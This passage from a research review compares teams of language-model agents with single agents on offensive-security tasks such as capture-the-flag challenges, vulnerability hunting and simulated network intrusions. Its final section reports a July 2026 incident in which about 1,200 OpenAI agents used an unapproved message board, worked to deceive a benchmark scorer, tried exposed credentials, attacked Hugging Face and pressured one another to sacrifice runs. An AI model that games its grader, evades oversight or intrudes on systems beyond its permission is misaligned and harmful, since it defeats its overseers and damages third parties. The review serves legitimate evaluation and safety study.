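Bouchari and colleagues gave their additional roles more to do. In their second design, an evaluator reviewed each action before the executor, the agent doing the work, could take it. The third design added a planner, which explored the website and wrote a plan for the other two to follow. All figures in the table are for GPT-5.

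| Design | Successful runs out of 90 | Challenges solved in all three runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 45 | 12 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With evaluator | 50 | 14 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| With planner and evaluator | 53 | 16 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

With a planner and evaluator, the system succeeded more often than one agent and spent about a third less, but took nearly three times as long. Much of the saving came from failed runs, in which the executor working alone tended to try one plausible idea after another until it reached the 50-step limit. With a plan, it usually gave up after about 40 steps. In one run, the lone executor found a way past a website's filter at step 31, then spent the remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag.

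This is the best evidence in security that assigning roles can justify its cost, though the improvement is only eight runs across 30 challenges. It doesn't show that the roles need separate agents. Because the roles take turns, one agent following the same instructions in sequence could probably do as well, by the argument in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. Claude Code, which can start subagents but rarely did, solved 63% of the challenges in single attempts, compared with an average of 59% for the three-role design. Claude Code cost about twice as much, and the two are hard to compare because they used different models.

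A comparison also depends on how good the single agent is. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three single-agent scaffolds. The agents had to find a vulnerability in real open-source software and write an input that would crash it. The model succeeded on all ten tasks with the OpenCode scaffold for a total of $8.58, on five with Cybench for $49.34, and on five with EnIGMA for $21.06. Each scaffold had only one run per task, but the difference is larger than any gain from the team arrangements in David and Gervais's study. A team built on OpenCode would therefore have looked much better than a single agent on Cybench, even if teamwork added nothing.

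The benefit of an added component can also vary with the scaffold. Lu and Chen tested PAgent, a method that shows an agent how much of the program its attempts have reached. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it raised successes from eight to ten and lowered the total cost. With another agent, EnIGMA, it reduced successes from five to three and increased the cost. A team design may likewise help one agent but not another, so evaluators need to test it with more than one scaffold before crediting the design.

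### Forty-five agents and a forum

In its search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave agents much more freedom to communicate. It started 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned a section of code to search.

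With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Dividing tokens by findings corrects for the difference in budget. The group used about 102,000 tokens per finding and the independent agents about 310,000, which makes the group look about three times as efficient.

But roughly half of the group's findings came from outside the core directories, the parts of each project where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. The group made about 133 findings inside the core directories. Dividing all 27 million tokens by that number gives about 203,000 tokens per finding.

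| Method and area | Findings | Tokens per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a forum, all code | 266 | 102,000 |
| Group with a forum, core directories only | about 133 | about 203,000 |
| Independent agents, core directories only | 21 | 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only findings in the core directories are counted. The rounded figures still put the group ahead by a factor of about 1.5, but "roughly half" is imprecise and 21 is a small number of findings. The calculation also slightly disadvantages the group, because it used some of its 27 million tokens to search elsewhere. But its members could choose the most promising places within the core directories, while each independent agent had to search the section it was given.

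The experiment therefore changed both whether the agents communicated and whether they could choose where to search. The choice of where to search may explain most of the difference, because code outside the core directories may contain more vulnerabilities that are easy to find, and agents could search there without a forum. Separating the two effects would require testing another 45 agents with the same instructions, token budget and freedom to choose where to search, but no way to communicate.

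Communication could still help in that test. Similar agents tend to make similar choices, so 45 copies with no forum might search the same few files and report the same faults. A forum lets them see which areas others have covered. Anthropic expects coordination and specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search eventually, and the agents in this group began to specialise. How much this contributed to the 266 findings is unknown.

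Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of findings, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. However, the independent agents found only 21, so the group also found more than half of theirs. Repeated runs of the same method also commonly overlap little. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), language models scanned the same JavaScript code five times with identical instructions. They made 161 distinct reports that did not match the findings of a conventional scanner. Of these, 80 appeared in just one of the five scans and only 22 in all five.

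Many of those 161 reports may have been false alarms, which would make them less repeatable than real vulnerabilities. Claude was much more consistent in reporting things that the conventional scanner had also found, with 134 of 158 appearing every time. Anthropic's arbiter tried to exclude invalid reports, but it also excluded known vulnerabilities, which are probably the ones that agents find most consistently. Without a second run of each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two sets comes from the forum rather than chance.

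The choice of model also seems to have mattered a great deal. A group using Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview group. An agent made the final decisions about validity, whereas David and Gervais required a working exploit, so the totals are not directly comparable with theirs.

### Equal budgets outside security

Researchers have compared teams and single agents more often on programming, mathematics and question answering than on cyber tasks. Many early comparisons let the team use far more tokens than the single agent. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran several well-known team designs with a newer model and found that most of the teams' original advantage disappeared. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a team originally scored 87.7% and a single agent 67.0%. With Gemini-2.0-Flash,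 the scores were 93.2% and 90.2%.

Part of that decline was inevitable, since an agent that already scores 90% leaves little room for improvement. The teams kept a consistent lead on AIME, a set of competition problems that was the hardest mathematics test in the study. But on AIME they read 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many, so their lead may have come from the extra computation.

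Kim and colleagues compared teams with a single agent using roughly equal computation, across nine models and six sets of tasks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Tasks | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
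| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all the tasks and team designs. The records of individual runs help explain why the results differ so much. For a financial question, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In the game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team split the same job among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check which materials were available and one to make the object, although only the last was necessary.

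Independent agents did worst overall in Kim and colleagues' study, averaging 37.0% compared with 46.6% for a single agent, but did best in David and Gervais's study. The different merging rules probably explain much of the difference, since Kim and colleagues combined all the outputs, including mistakes, while David and Gervais kept only the best result.

Of the six sets of tasks, the command-line tasks are the closest to security work, and some of them concern security. But each combination of model and arrangement was tested on only 20 of these tasks, so the results are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The budgets were also tiny for a cyber operation. Systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while the agents in Lu and Chen's study used 1 million to 14.5 million tokens per task, depending on the scaffold and method. Splitting 4,800 tokens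 among several agents leaves each with very little, so the losses might be smaller in a longer task.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. By a result called the data processing inequality,

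I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting information can lose some of it but cannot add any. The same reasoning applies to mistakes. An agent that has *C* could write the messages itself and then answer exactly as the team would. The best possible use of *C* therefore cannot produce more errors than the best possible use of *M*.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has, which real models do not do. It also assumes that the team's messages contain nothing from outside *C*, which is reasonable when a question comes with all its material. In an intrusion, however, agents gather information as they go, and two agents that explore different machines will each learn things the other does not. A single agent would have to spend part of its budget visiting both machines before the inequality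 applied to it.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the founder of a particular company was born. They compared a single agent with five team designs, using four models and two sets of questions, and capped the tokens each system could spend on reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared: the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for any system to reason usefully.

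On the harder set of questions, a single agent using Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly answered 124 questions that a team working in sequence got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names. Sometimes this led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question.

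When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the supplied text with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. The single agent also kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences instead. The records of a long intrusion are full of irrelevant output, which seems closer to the added sentences than to scrambled text. If so, irrelevant output alone may be a poor reason to use a team, though the study did not involve tools or anything as long as an intrusion.

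The experiments in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* support its proof that one agent can reproduce a sequence of roles. Using GPT-4o mini, one agent playing every role in a single conversation scored 92.1% on HumanEval, while separate agents scored 91.6%. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 54.1% and 53.4%, and the single agent cost about 17% less. The pattern also held for planning trips with tools. However, separate agents did better with a second automatically designed workflow, scoring 72.1% on a set of chained questions against the single agent's 68.4%. The cost figures assume ideal reuse of stored computation, so real savings could be smaller.

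A single agent cannot reproduce a team of different models. The same paper tested a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it generally did about as well as the better of the two models filling several roles on its own. Kim and colleagues also mixed models in 13 configurations on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In teams of peers, mixing raised the score by 2.0 points, mostly because of the stronger member. Neither study combined models with different specialities, which would better test whether variety reduces correlated failure.

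All three studies favour a single agent, or find no advantage for a team, when each step depends on the one before and one context window can hold everything relevant. Only Kim and colleagues found a large gain for teams at equal computation, and it came from financial questions whose parts agents could research separately. Searching 15 software projects for vulnerabilities seems to be similarly divisible. Turning one weakness into a working exploit seems more like a task where each step depends on the last, and an agent that already understands the weakness gains little by explaining it to another copy of itself.

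## Do teams still help now that single models can run long intrusions?

In 2024 and 2025, several systems that split the work of an intrusion into roles did far better than a single agent using the same model. Much of their lead came from aids such as reference documents, reliable programs for carrying out each step, and notes kept from one attempt to the next, rather than from teamwork. A single agent can use all of these aids, and newer models need some of them less. It is still unclear whether newer models gain more from working together on larger jobs.

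### A planner and its specialists

Researchers built the first teams to address a weakness of single agents. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), one GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. An agent without a description has to guess what kind of vulnerability to look for, and GPT-4 agents were bad at abandoning one guess and trying another.

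*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a planner explored a website and decided which kinds of vulnerability to try and on which pages. A manager then chose among six agents, most of which specialized in one kind of web vulnerability, and read the records of earlier attempts before sending in the next agent. In one operation, the manager used what two specialists had learned about the site to give a narrower target to a third, which succeeded.

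The researchers tested the team on 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. The team succeeded in 18% of runs, 4.3 times the single agent's rate. Within five runs, it exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once, 2.0 times the single agent's rate, so retrying cut the team's relative advantage by about half.

These percentages are based on very few successes. With five runs on each of 14 vulnerabilities, or 70 runs, the published ratios are consistent with 13 successes for the team and three for the single agent.

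Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the GPT-4 system one at a time. Replacing the specialists with a single general-purpose agent roughly halved the success rate per run. Removing each specialist's five or six reference documents also roughly halved it, but a single agent could have read those documents too. Using the specialists in random order, with no agent directing them, cut the rate to a thirteenth, or about one success in 70 runs.

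The comparison with the single agent is less clear, because one team run could contain many attempts. In the operation described above, three specialists made three attempts each. A team run cost $4.39 on average, and the single agent in the earlier study cost $3.52 per run, so the budgets may have been similar. However, that earlier agent had the descriptions and worked on different vulnerabilities.

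The same team design had no success with two open-weight models of the time, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. These models refused more often than GPT-4 and tended to repeat the same failed approach.

### What made Incalmo succeed

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested systems on whole networks instead of single websites and reported a much larger lead. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with known vulnerabilities and no defenders. A system succeeded on a network if it reached at least one important machine or set of data in any of five trials of up to 75 minutes each.

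With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks. The best single-agent baseline, in which the same model wrote its own commands, succeeded on three. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, while the baseline did not do so on any.

A survey by He and colleagues classes Incalmo as a multi-agent system, but in its main form only the planner is a language model. The planner can request five kinds of task: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain fuller control of a machine, and copy data out. Ordinary programs, which Singer and colleagues call task agents, turn each request into detailed commands. Other software records what the system has learned about the network, works out possible routes through it, and maintains access to compromised machines.

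The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time:

| Version | Networks tested | Networks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with each of ten models | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Planner chooses from 19 detailed actions instead of the five tasks | 10 | 0 with every model |
| Planner cannot consult the network record or the routes | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer than the full system |
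| Language-model agents carry out all five tasks | 3 | 0 |

The five-task vocabulary was therefore essential, although its value includes the expert knowledge built into the task programs. The shared record of the network mattered less, but the test probably understates the record's value because the task programs could still consult it when the planner could not.

Only the last version is a team of language-model agents, and it failed on all three networks. It used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and each agent had only ten exchanges to complete a task, so a newer model with more exchanges might do better. Replacing one program at a time worked better, and the system succeeded on all three networks when a language-model agent handled only the moves between machines. Errors probably compounded once every step depended on a model.

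The 37-to-3 result thus measures the value of good tools for a single planner. The baseline's failures fit this reading. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the baseline's actions were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out another 6% to 41% incorrectly. Raw output also filled its context window. One run of 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

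Good tools made up for a weaker model in a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database with Incalmo's help, while the larger Sonnet 4, working without Incalmo, obtained one file. The tools had some advantage on these networks because some of them were built with the test scenarios in mind, as Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges.

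### CAESAR's comparison with a single agent

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAESAR, a team of language-model agents with five roles. A detective gathers evidence, a strategist proposes explanations, a general chooses a plan within a budget, executors carry it out, and a validator checks the results. Only the validator can add to the team's permanent memory, which keeps unverified guesses out of later rounds.

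The researchers tested CAESAR on 25 capture-the-flag tasks from a 2021 competition, five in each of five categories. They used four models and ran every task five times. With GPT-5, the agent team succeeded in 44.8% of runs and a single agent in 9.6%. The agent team also did better than the single agent with each of the other three models.

Besides coordination, the two conditions differed in who ran the commands. CAESAR's executors ran their own, whereas a human operator ran the single agent's commands and pasted back the output. Qi and colleagues explain that most current models cannot run arbitrary commands by themselves. But in the capture-the-flag study by Bouchari and colleagues, a single GPT-5 agent worked directly in a terminal and succeeded in half of its runs on a different set of challenges.

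The human operator must have slowed the single agent down. CAESAR issued 934 commands during one task, and a person would have had to enter one about every four seconds to match that within the one-hour limit on each run. With GPT-5, the single agent averaged 46 to 65 minutes per task, close to the limit or beyond it, while the team averaged 24 to 30 minutes. Many of the single agent's failures may simply have been timeouts.

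CAESAR also kept its memory between the five attempts at a task, and the three categories in the table show how much this could matter. All the results are for GPT-5, and the first-run figures are approximate.

| Category | Team, first run | Team, average of five runs | Single agent, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 40% | 64% | 28% |
| Analysing compiled programs | 0% | 36% | 0% |
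| Memory errors | 20% | 48% | 8% |

The team led by at most about 12 percentage points in these categories on the first run, before it had any notes on a task. Averaged over five runs, it led by 36 to 40 points. With five tasks per category, one extra success moves a first-run figure by 20 points, so the early lead could be chance. The later improvement looks less likely to be chance, but a single agent could also keep notes on its earlier attempts. In the other two categories, cryptography and miscellaneous tasks, the team's results varied without a clear trend.

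A smaller experiment in the same paper tested persuasion. A simulated executive guarded three secrets, and a team and a single agent each tried to obtain them in ten rounds of conversation. The team obtained 14 secrets in total and the single agent seven, but the executive detected the team in six rounds and the single agent in two. Qi and colleagues conclude that teams are stealthier, but their counts contradict this. The counts fit the earlier point that several agents acting at once give defenders more chances to notice them.

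### Memory, planning and the choice of model

If notes and tools explain much of a team's lead, what a system can do should matter more than how many agents it has. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, reached this conclusion after comparing three models working alone with three systems built from several modules. The modular systems completed between 25.9% and 52.1% of the steps in a set of penetration-testing tasks. The researchers then gave each system five additional functions and reported how many percentage points each one added:

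| Function | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting completion rate | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Memory shared across the operation | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between modules | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks before using a tool | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Replanning after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of live network events | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

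Replanning made the largest difference for two of the three systems. Messages between modules also helped all three, mainly by fixing a problem that dividing the system had created. When one module scans a network and another attacks it, the second needs the first one's results, which a single agent already has in its history. Huang and colleagues found that single models generally kept track of context better than modular systems without the additions.

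The exact gains may not be reliable, because in every column the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Five functions tested separately would be very unlikely to account for every remaining failure in three different systems. The researchers may have added the functions one after another, or assigned each failure to the function that should have prevented it. Either way, the table is better evidence that all five functions matter than of how much each one contributes.

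Bouchari and colleagues' tests on 30 web challenges show the effects of the model and the roles separately. With the older GPT-4.1, a single agent solved only nine challenges, compared with 19 for GPT-5, and adding roles did not raise that total. The better model therefore let the system solve more challenges, and the roles helped it solve them more reliably.

The system was limited mainly by whether it could recognise the vulnerability. The planner identified the right kind of vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the system solved 19 of those. Three of the four it failed to solve needed a browser, which it lacked. In the remaining seven challenges, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the vulnerability.

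Claude Code matched that total, although it was not designed for security work. It averaged under five minutes per challenge, compared with 15 for the three-role system, though it ran a different model. One of the challenges it failed required several actions at exactly the same time. Claude Code could have started subagents to act in parallel, but it did not identify the need for them, so its ability to form a team did not help.

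Changing the model can have a much larger effect than any of these additions. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) tested one multi-agent design with seven models on 50 capture-the-flag tasks. The design solved 8% of the tasks with Llama 4 Maverick and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4. Incalmo's results varied much less across models, some of them small, ranging from six to nine networks out of ten. The tasks were different, but the contrast makes sense because Incalmo's programs did the detailed work correctly whichever model was planning, whereas a team of language-model agents depends on the model at every step.

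### Do better models make teams unnecessary?

Researchers could conclude from these results that teams will lose their advantage, because stronger models can do for themselves what scaffolds used to do for them. They could also conclude the opposite, that teams will regain an advantage on larger jobs, because stronger models also coordinate better.

Anthropic's later tests on Incalmo's networks, reported in *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges* (2026), support the first view. Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools gave up during reconnaissance. With Incalmo, it got further because the toolkit identified and exploited the vulnerability for it. Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerability itself using standard tools. According to Anthropic, it could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the OpenAI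 models that completed AISI's hardest range in every run are far more capable than Sonnet 4.5.

But Sonnet 4.5 replaced Incalmo's programs, not a team of models. Its success shows that a stronger model needs less help with commands and exploits, though it might still gain from a second agent that had explored another part of the network.

Programming studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues test this more directly. In both, the team's lead over a single agent shrank when a newer model replaced an older one.

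A better single agent leaves a team less room for improvement, so a fairer measure is the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminates. On Gao and colleagues' programming problems, the single agent originally failed 33.0% and the team 12.3%, so the team eliminated 63% of the failures. With the newer model, the failure rates were 9.8% and 6.8%, so the team eliminated 31%. Teamwork therefore helped less with the newer model even by this measure. However, these problems were short enough for one agent to keep track of easily.

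For the second view, the most direct evidence in security comes from CAESAR. Qi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of coordination grows with a model's reasoning ability. Averaging their results over all 25 tasks gives these success rates:

| Model | Single agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.6% | 44.8% | 35.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.8% | 29.6% | 28.8 points |
| Grok-4 | 9.6% | 35.2% | 25.6 points |
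| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 13.6 points |

How well a model did alone was a poor guide to how much it gained from teamwork. GPT-5 gained the most and DeepSeek-R1 the least, as the second view predicts. But Grok-4 did as well as GPT-5 alone and gained almost ten points less, while Gemini 2.5 was as weak as DeepSeek-R1 alone and gained twice as much. The human operator may also have kept all four single agents so close to zero that we can learn little about the models from their scores. The paper also gives conflicting results for Grok-4, whose team solved one task every time according to the text but only 60% of the time according to the table.

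Other evidence shows that groups of stronger models achieve more, but not that they gain more from working as a group. Shao and colleagues did not compare their team with single agents running the same seven models, so the range from 8% to 76% may only reflect how good each model is. The Mythos Preview group's lead over the Opus 4.8 group in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities may also only reflect better individual agents. Anthropic's experiment with hidden facts is more informative, because the groups' mistakes there came from poor communication, and Mythos 5 made far fewer of them than the other models.

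Better communication will help only if the agents have something to tell one another. One agent can probably keep track of the whole network of a forty-person accounting firm, but not that of a multinational company with 50,000 machines. There, several agents could explore different offices at once, and one agent might find a login that works in another office. The two views may both be right, about jobs of different sizes. As models improve, one agent may be able to manage jobs that once needed a team, while teams become useful for jobs that nobody would have attempted before.

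### A result that would separate the two views

Running newer models on Incalmo's 40 networks would not settle the question, because once a single agent succeeds on nearly all of them, a team can barely improve on that, whichever view is correct. The networks need to grow as models get stronger, so that a single agent still fails about as often as before.

The following success rates are invented to illustrate the difference. Both arrangements have the same total budget, the same tools, and the same opportunity to keep notes and start with a fresh context window.

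| Test | Single agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 50 machines | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Newer model, 50 machines | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Newer model, 2,000 machines, if models absorb the benefit of teams | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Newer model, 2,000 machines, if models coordinate better | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

The first two rows fit both views. Only the larger network distinguishes between them, because the single agent has as much room for improvement there as the older model had on the smaller network. The test would also need independent parallel runs with the same budget, to check that a 25-point lead came from sharing information and not just from making several attempts.

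A team's lead over a single agent may depend on the network's shape as well as its size. A network can be hard because it has many separate branches, or because it has one long chain of machines that an intruder must take over in order. If the team leads because of better coordination, its lead should be larger on the branching network, where agents can learn different things at the same time. If its lead is just as large on the single chain, its members more likely benefit from shorter histories or from checking one another's work. A single agent can get much of that benefit by clearing its context window and reviewing its own steps.

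The first view currently has better support for jobs that fit comfortably in one agent's context window. The second remains plausible for larger jobs, but neither CAESAR's tasks nor Incalmo's networks were large enough to test it.

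## What did the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident do together?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They shared discoveries, divided up work, made rules for common resources, and sometimes gave up their own runs to learn something for the others. The incident shows in unusual detail how a large group of agents can organise itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how much coordination helps, because no comparable group worked without a message board.

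*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own reports.

### From a request for help to an attack

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified vulnerability. About 95% of the agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

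Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents found a channel that OpenAI had not approved and used it as a message board. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main board and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

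Within four hours, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. But under their instructions, they would fail if they did not use the specified vulnerability, and they inferred from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check the record of their actions. The group spent most of its effort over the next two days trying to find a way to deceive that scorer. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

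The table lists the group's main activity each day and the number of actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed for that day, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The count for 9 July covers preparations for the attack.

| Date | What the group mainly did | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Organised its work on deceiving the scorer | 3,779 |
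| 10 July | Found exposed Hugging Face login credentials and began trying them | 1,135 |
| 11 July | Moved to the attack in large numbers | 7,677 |
| 12 July | Continued the attack after many agents had stopped | 3,892 |
| 13 July | Lost access when Hugging Face locked it out | 1,130 |

The attack looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI, attributes it to one "autonomous agent framework" acting through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. Fetterman instead uses "swarm" for the agents themselves, defining it as a group of any size that coordinates toward a shared objective.

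### Requests, findings and assignments

The agents appear to have spent far more effort sharing information than directing one another. Between 7 and 13 July, they posted 37,386 messages containing information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results, and 3,810 messages about coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. These counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words.

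Agents often understood very short messages immediately, even when they seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similarity makes agents more likely to fail together, but here it may also have helped them communicate in fewer words.

Some agents had identical tasks and formed teams to work on them. The most important partnership began about ten hours after the main board started, when an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder sent it notes on the work so far, including what others had already checked, so that it could take over the research. In the accounting-firm example, Agent A had no successor to take over when its tokens ran out.

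The newcomer became the group's main coordinator for the next two days. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other agents began coordinating the attack. These percentages are rough because the researchers counted its assignments and the group's total in different ways.

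Agents that accepted assignments from the coordinator often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond the agents it messaged directly. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even at 48%, about half the agents would be outside the coordinator's chain of command. The group therefore resembled an open forum, in which a few agents ran projects and others joined them, rather than a hierarchy or a set of equal peers.

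The group also developed conventions that nobody had assigned. Agents initially posted almost everything in one long list, which became slow to read. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, created its own mailbox and told others how to leave messages in it. Agents began copying the convention the next day, and by 13 July they had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes. Experiments lasting an hour or two would probably have missed the development of this convention.

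Sharing reports helped the agents correct some mistakes but also spread others. The machines they ran on sometimes reset without warning, and one agent suggested that they were running out of memory. Others reported resets with plenty of memory free, so the group dropped that explanation. Later, an agent used the interval between two waves of resets to predict another, and persuaded several agents to hurry their experiments, but the wave did not come when predicted.

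According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, believes OpenAI agents also took over a developer's website and used it as another improvised message board.

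### Rules for shared resources

Hundreds of agents using the same files and accounts can easily undo one another's work, so the group used a small set of labels. Agents used "Owner" to mark the agent responsible for something, "HOLD" to ask others not to touch it, and "STOP" and "VETO" to object to an action an agent had proposed.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only the owner was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared while the owner was not responding, and a teammate had a copy. The teammate weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, and looked up what another agent had done in a similar case. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

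One agent's veto could also stop another from acting. During the search for data on Hugging Face, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but before doing so it asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent dropped the idea, although both agents were using a computer without permission.

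Other agents followed the rules in name only. One proposed a risky step and gave the rest of the group about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Another agent put a hold on some shared files but found that someone had overwritten them anyway. A scheduled job was about to run the wrong version, so the agent rushed to restore the files and warn the others.

The labels also relied on agents posting under their own names. On 13 July, an agent mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

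### Agents that gave up their own runs

The most unusual form of cooperation was an experiment that could make an agent fail its own task. An agent normally learns nothing about how it is graded, because its run ends when it submits its work. One agent pointed out that a volunteer could arrange for information about the grading to reach the board after the volunteer's run had ended. The volunteer would gain nothing, and a malfunction might interrupt the grading and make it fail.

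Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July. They caused some false alarms and had to post corrections, but a few showed that the idea could work. Interest then faded until the coordinator put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July, after getting technical help from at least six agents, a volunteer sent back part of the command that starts the scorer. Later volunteers used this to plan more precise experiments.

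When its own turn came, the agent that had proposed the idea prepared an ambitious version but removed it minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the danger to its task was greater than the likely benefit.

Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. One agent had promised to take part in a different experiment, which would probably make its own task impossible, and then tried to delay. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against the value to the group and decided to go ahead, though it is unclear whether it did.

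Many volunteers had already seen the flag without using the specified vulnerability, and they expected the scorer to find this in their records and fail them. They had little to lose by helping, so their behaviour may be weaker evidence of how agents with a good chance of success would act. However, one volunteer agreed to stop early with a very large budget left.

The agents could also learn from one another's failed experiments. On 9 July, an agent with little budget left agreed to a test that might permanently end its run, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone on the board not to repeat the test. An agent working alone could not have learned this, because the test would have ended its run, and agents running independently in parallel could each have made the same mistake.

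### How hundreds of agents changed course

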